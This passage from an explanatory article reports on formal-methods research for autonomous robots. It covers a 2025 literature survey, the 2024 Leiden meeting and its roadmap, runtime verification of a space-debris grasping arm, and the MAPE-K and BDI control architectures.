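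The organisers have invited papers on special topics. The topic for 2025 was teams of humans and AI, including models of human behaviour and swarms under human control. The topic for 2026 is neurosymbolic AI, which combines logic and other explicit representations of knowledge with neural networks. Suggested subjects include building such knowledge into language models and training neural networks to write logical formulas. The second is close to Ferrando's idea of drafting specifications.

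### How the themes compare with the wider field

Farrell and Luckcuck returned to the subject of their earlier survey in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi et al., 2025), written with two colleagues from the Norwegian University of Life Sciences. They searched IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library and Google Scholar and got 20,764 results. After filtering these by keyword and reading what was left, they had 181 papers from 2007 to 2024.

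Model checking was still by far the most common method, with 130 papers. Runtime verification came second with 24, and its use had grown substantially since 2013. Thirty-one papers, or 17%, combined several formal methods, compared with 13% in the earlier survey. Papers that applied formal methods to a learned component also numbered 31. They had become more common since 2018, but there were only six in 2024, the year with the most.

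The workshop has moved in the same direction as the field and seems to have gone further with monitors, which appear in four of its ten papers for 2025 but only 13% of those in the survey. Ten papers are too few to support a firm conclusion, though. Work that is purely about requirements, like the space catalogue, looks rarer elsewhere, since only six of the 181 papers used formal specification alone. Azaiez and colleagues did not count papers that produce evidence for regulators, so we can't compare the workshop with the field on that theme.

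They also warn that their search terms included model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving, which may have inflated the figures for all three. They left out Springer's database because it did not suit their search method, although Springer publishes much of the research on formal methods. They could probably find FMAS papers in EPTCS only through Google Scholar, where their export tool stopped at 999 results, so the survey likely contains few papers from the workshop.

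## The 2024 Leiden meeting on reliable autonomous systems, and its report

From 10 to 14 June 2024, a group of 30 researchers met at the Lorentz Center, a venue for scientific workshops in Leiden, to discuss unsolved problems in making autonomous systems reliable. Farrell and Luckcuck organised the meeting with Angelo Ferrando of the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia and Rafael Cardoso of the University of Aberdeen, who run a related workshop called Agents and Robots for reliable Engineered Autonomy (AREA). The participants listened to talks and then split into groups to discuss verification, engineering for the real world, and software architecture. Their report, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, is dated 25 June 2026.

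### AREA and FMAS

AREA grew out of research on software agents, programs that pursue goals and choose their own actions. Ferrando and Cardoso (2023), in *Proceedings of the Third Workshop on Agents and Robots*, explain that developers had mostly used agents inside other software, while robots were moving out of factories into less predictable surroundings. They wanted researchers from the two fields to work together, particularly on verification. The first AREA workshop, free and online in 2020, had 80 participants, with about 40 present at a time. The second, in Vienna in 2022, charged a fee and had an average of 20 participants, according to AIhub's *What happens when we mix multi-agent systems, robotics, software engineering, and verification* (2022).

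The Leiden report says that FMAS often lacks detailed industrial-scale cases, which are more typical of AREA, while people at AREA tend not to know what formal methods offer. This contrast is a little overstated, since AREA's 2023 programme included papers on model checking, runtime verification and safety cases for nuclear robots. The four organisers had also worked together before, for example on a 2020 paper about verifying an autonomous version of the Mars rover Curiosity. The bigger difference may be where the workshops meet. FMAS is usually held alongside a formal methods conference and AREA alongside an AI conference, so people who attend only their own field's conferences would rarely come across the other workshop.

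### The case studies

The discussions used 11 case studies as concrete examples, including a drone that inspects mines, another that puts out fires, an underwater vehicle that follows pipes, and DAISY, a system that suggests diagnoses to emergency department staff. Most are still research prototypes, so they only partly make up for the lack of industrial cases at FMAS. DAISY's designers, for example, worked with clinicians and patients but had not yet evaluated it on real patients. For nine of the 11 cases, the report cites a paper that someone at the meeting co-wrote, so the collection reflects the participants' own work more than the range of robots in use.

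One group scored each case from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics, such as risk, regulation and how quickly a person would have to take over. Every case got 4 or 5 for risk, while the scores for regulation ranged from 1 to 5. The group suggested that engineers could score verification techniques in the same way and choose one whose profile matched their system. It calls its scores subjective and did not publish any for the techniques, so the idea remains untested.

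### A robot arm for space debris

One case study is a robot arm meant to capture spent rocket motors in orbit. A camera on the spacecraft records the motor's nozzle as a three-dimensional cloud of points. One program cleans up the cloud, and another divides the nozzle into smooth patches and picks the best place to grip. The arm then grips the nozzle there and pulls it closer. Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022) describe in *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* how they verified this system when it was already almost complete.

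The team wrote 20 requirements and put them into FRET's restricted English. The two top-level requirements are that the spacecraft must grasp the target at the best point and draw it closer, and that it must not collide with the target. The other 18 cover details such as the force of the grip.

The team used Dafny's built-in prover to prove five requirements for the two programs, including that cleaning up never leaves an empty point cloud and that the software raises a flag if it finds nowhere to grip. As in Safe-ROS, though, the proofs are about a Dafny version of Python software. This version replaces some of the functions with simpler ones. If one cleaning step would remove every point for being too far away, the Dafny version returns the original cloud instead. This makes it possible to prove that the cloud is never empty, but the next program may then look for a grip on the background.

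Monitors covered eight requirements, one of which the proofs also covered. The rule that the arm must capture the target at the chosen point became:

■ (grasp → near)

The symbol ■ means "at every moment so far". Until the gripper closes, the monitor's verdict is "satisfied so far". After that, the monitor must receive a report that the gripper is near the chosen point. If the report puts the gripper elsewhere, the verdict changes permanently to "violated". A "satisfied" verdict becomes final only when the run ends, because a later grasp could still be in the wrong place.

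Monitors like these can run alongside the arm, but in the experiments the team ran them on log files afterwards. Farrell and colleagues point out that the check is the same either way. But a live monitor would also have to be fast enough, and the spacecraft would have to act on its warning. In one test, the team deliberately reduced the grip to 40 newtons. The target slipped out of the gripper during the pull, and the monitors for grip force and pulling distance both reported a violation. The log records the loss of contact right after the low force, so a live warning might have come too late to save the grasp.

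The simulated arm met the requirements. The team then moved to a laboratory with two industrial arms, one of which held the target and could move it as if it were weightless. There the monitors reported two violations. The arm was supposed to pull the target between 0.3 and 0.5 metres, but its safety mode enforced a shorter pull. The gripper was supposed to apply 180 newtons, its maximum, which it could not always reach. The team changed the requirements to 0.2–0.5 metres and 100–180 newtons.

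The monitors had detected something that the simulation had not shown. But when engineers adjust a requirement to what the hardware can do, meeting it no longer shows that the hardware is good enough. The team based the new figures on experiments and similar cases, which gives them some support. Engineers on a real mission would have to work out the minimum force from the debris they meant to catch.

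Three requirements had neither a proof nor a monitor. One was that the target must be motionless before contact, which was true in the experiments because they used a stationary target. In orbit, the spacecraft would first have to match the debris's motion, and the team acknowledge that it would need a way to check the match.

### What engineers could adopt now, and what nobody has solved

According to the report, academics already have techniques for some of the challenges, but few practitioners use them, and other challenges are still unsolved. The discussion supports a rough division into these two groups, though the report doesn't sort the challenges this way itself.

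Engineers could already write formal requirements before building a system, and the debris team found that writing them was useful even after the system was built. Engineers could also put safety functions in a separate subsystem, as in Safe-ROS, and keep logs that let investigators trace a decision. They could also specify each component by what it assumes and what it guarantees. For example, the program that picks a grip assumes that the point cloud is not empty, and the program before it guarantees this. Different teams can then verify the two programs with different tools.

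It would also help to state the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, known as its "operational design domain". According to the report, the clearest successes so far are robots in closed factories and warehouses, where engineers can control those conditions.

Perception is probably the hardest of the unsolved problems. There is no accepted way to specify formally what a camera system should recognise, and an error rate is inadequate because some errors matter much more than others. A car that mistakes a give-way sign for a stop sign loses a few seconds, but one that mistakes it for a 30 mph sign may cause a crash. A car might also mistake a person in an advertisement on the side of a bus for a pedestrian crossing the road. Training data may contain too few people with umbrellas, and it cannot contain street furniture that nobody has designed yet. Some social requirements are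 just as hard to specify, such as letting people pass when it would be rude in the local culture not to.

It is also unclear how to combine different kinds of evidence. If engineers prove that a car's braking logic is correct, test its camera on a million pictures and run the whole car in simulation for a year, they have no agreed way to turn the results into an overall level of confidence, or to tell how many tests would be enough. They may not even be sure that the three results concern the same property.

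After release, a new sensor, a software update or a change in the law can invalidate earlier verification results, and engineers need to know how much of the work to repeat. The report recommends designs that let them re-verify only the affected parts. Existing standards do not suit systems that learn or adapt, so even a team with good evidence may struggle to get approval.

### Rules, learning and two control architectures

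Many of the unsolved problems come from components that learn. The report distinguishes symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and facts, from sub-symbolic AI, such as neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training. Symbolic systems, such as the Highway Code agent, are often easier to understand and verify, but learned systems typically scale better. Nobody could write rules for every way a pedestrian might look to a camera, but a network can learn to recognise pedestrians from a large collection of pictures.

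This trade-off has exceptions. A program with many rules can have too many states to search. The satellite fault detectors presented at FMAS in 2025 were neural networks, but small enough for a tool to check fully. Many robots also need both approaches, with a network to interpret the camera image and rules to choose a response.

Researchers have tried to get the benefits of both. One method adds a "shield" that blocks any action that would break a stated safety rule, both during training and in use. But the guarantee depends on a simplified model of the surroundings, and it is still difficult to make such models both correct and useful. The report also discusses confining AI to parts of a system that are not safety-critical. That may work in a warehouse, but a driverless car can hardly stop for pedestrians without a learned component to detect them.

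The report then compares two architectures, or ways of organising the software that makes decisions. One, MAPE-K, comes from research on software that adapts itself. It is a loop of four steps (monitor, analyse, plan, execute) that share a store of knowledge, and its main purpose is to keep a system within safe limits as conditions change. If the underwater vehicle's battery ran down too fast, the loop would monitor the charge, analyse whether it would last, plan a lower speed and execute the change.

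BDI (belief, desire and intention) is the tradition behind agents like those in the Highway Code car and Safe-ROS. In the same situation, a BDI agent might have the belief "battery low" and the goals of finishing the inspection and returning safely. It would choose a plan, such as turning back. An engineer could later see which belief and goal had led to that plan, whereas a MAPE-K log would show how the system had adapted, step by step.

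MAPE-K is a general design that programmers can implement in many ways, while BDI is a way of writing and running an agent, so the two do not really compete. The report describes four ways to combine them:

- A BDI agent carries out the "analyse" and "plan" steps of a MAPE-K loop.
- A MAPE-K loop supervises a BDI agent and changes its goals or plans, for example when communication fails.
- A BDI agent switches between several MAPE-K loops, one for each stage of a mission.
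- A BDI agent guards another controller and blocks its unsafe actions, much as in Safe-ROS.

Researchers have demonstrated the first combination on SUAVE, a test problem in which an underwater vehicle inspects a pipeline. But the report gives no measurements showing whether any of the four makes a system safer or easier to verify. It also says that other architectures, such as state machines, may suit some fields better.

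### The roadmap

Participants split into three groups to fill in a blank roadmap with what the future should look like, how to get there, and what the important milestones are. The report merges their answers. The first milestone is a seamless combination of MAPE-K and BDI. The next milestones are neurosymbolic systems with mathematical proofs of their behaviour, a common framework for specifications, and verified robot software with mature tools. Participants hoped that these would earn public trust and lead to "self-verifying" systems, which would check their own behaviour while running and adapt or fail safely without outside help.

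The report also lists things to produce along the way. These include an assurance case, which is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose.

| Period | Deliverables |
|---|---|
| 0–10 years | benchmark case studies; standard terminology; standard scoring rubrics; templates for evidence |
| 10–20 years | languages for specifying what components assume and guarantee; automatic generation of monitors; reusable patterns for assurance cases; tools that work together |
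| More than 20 years | self-monitoring and self-verifying systems; broad acceptance by regulators; certified neurosymbolic autonomy |

These periods are very wide, and the report does not explain how its authors chose them. Some of the deliverables already exist in a simpler form. For example, the debris team generated monitors from formal requirements in 2022, but the roadmap calls for monitors that can keep up with systems that change. The report mentions large language models only in a warning about energy use. This is a real omission in a 2026 report, since Ferrando had proposed in 2025 that they could draft specifications for monitors.

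The roadmap is also a consensus of invited participants, not a measurement of what the field needs. Of the 31 people listed in the report, including the organisers, 29 were at universities or similar institutes, six of them at Manchester. Of the other two, one worked for the company Kernkonzept and one for ONERA, the French aerospace research centre. The organisers write that industry practitioners and representatives of affected sectors took part, but the list includes no regulator. The forecast that regulators will need more than 20 years to accept autonomous systems broadly therefore comes mostly from academics. People who develop formal methods are also likely to favour their wider use, though the report warns against assuming that formal methods are always the answer.

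*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) describes another workshop, which started from more specific questions, including what evidence people expect in an assurance case for an autonomous robot. The Leiden roadmap includes templates for such evidence but does not specify what they should contain.

### Since the meeting

The Lorentz Center's announcement, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, promised a white paper with a research roadmap and described the meeting as the foundation for a joint research community that would apply for grants. The 2026 report provides the roadmap but describes the grants and new collaborations as still to come.

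AREA and FMAS remain separate workshops, but some of the same people contribute to both. Farrell and Luckcuck served on the programme committee of the fifth AREA workshop (Agents and Robots for reliable Engineered Autonomy), held in Bologna in October 2025. The programme included a paper on combining evidence from different verification methods, co-written by Fisher and Dennis, who had both been in Leiden. The organisers had worked together before the Leiden meeting, so it is hard to tell how much of this overlap is due to it. The two workshops again chose different host conferences for 2026, and AREA announced that its sixth workshop would meet alongside PAAMS, a conference on software agents.

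The Leiden meeting shares its name with an unrelated IEEE conference, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, which first met in Worcester, Massachusetts, in May 2025.

The organisers also planned a special theme in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*, with a summary of the report, papers from the group discussions and invited articles. The theme does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. The journal's theme issue that year on safe, secure and robust AI for safety-critical systems, guest-edited by Higham (2026), was a different project.
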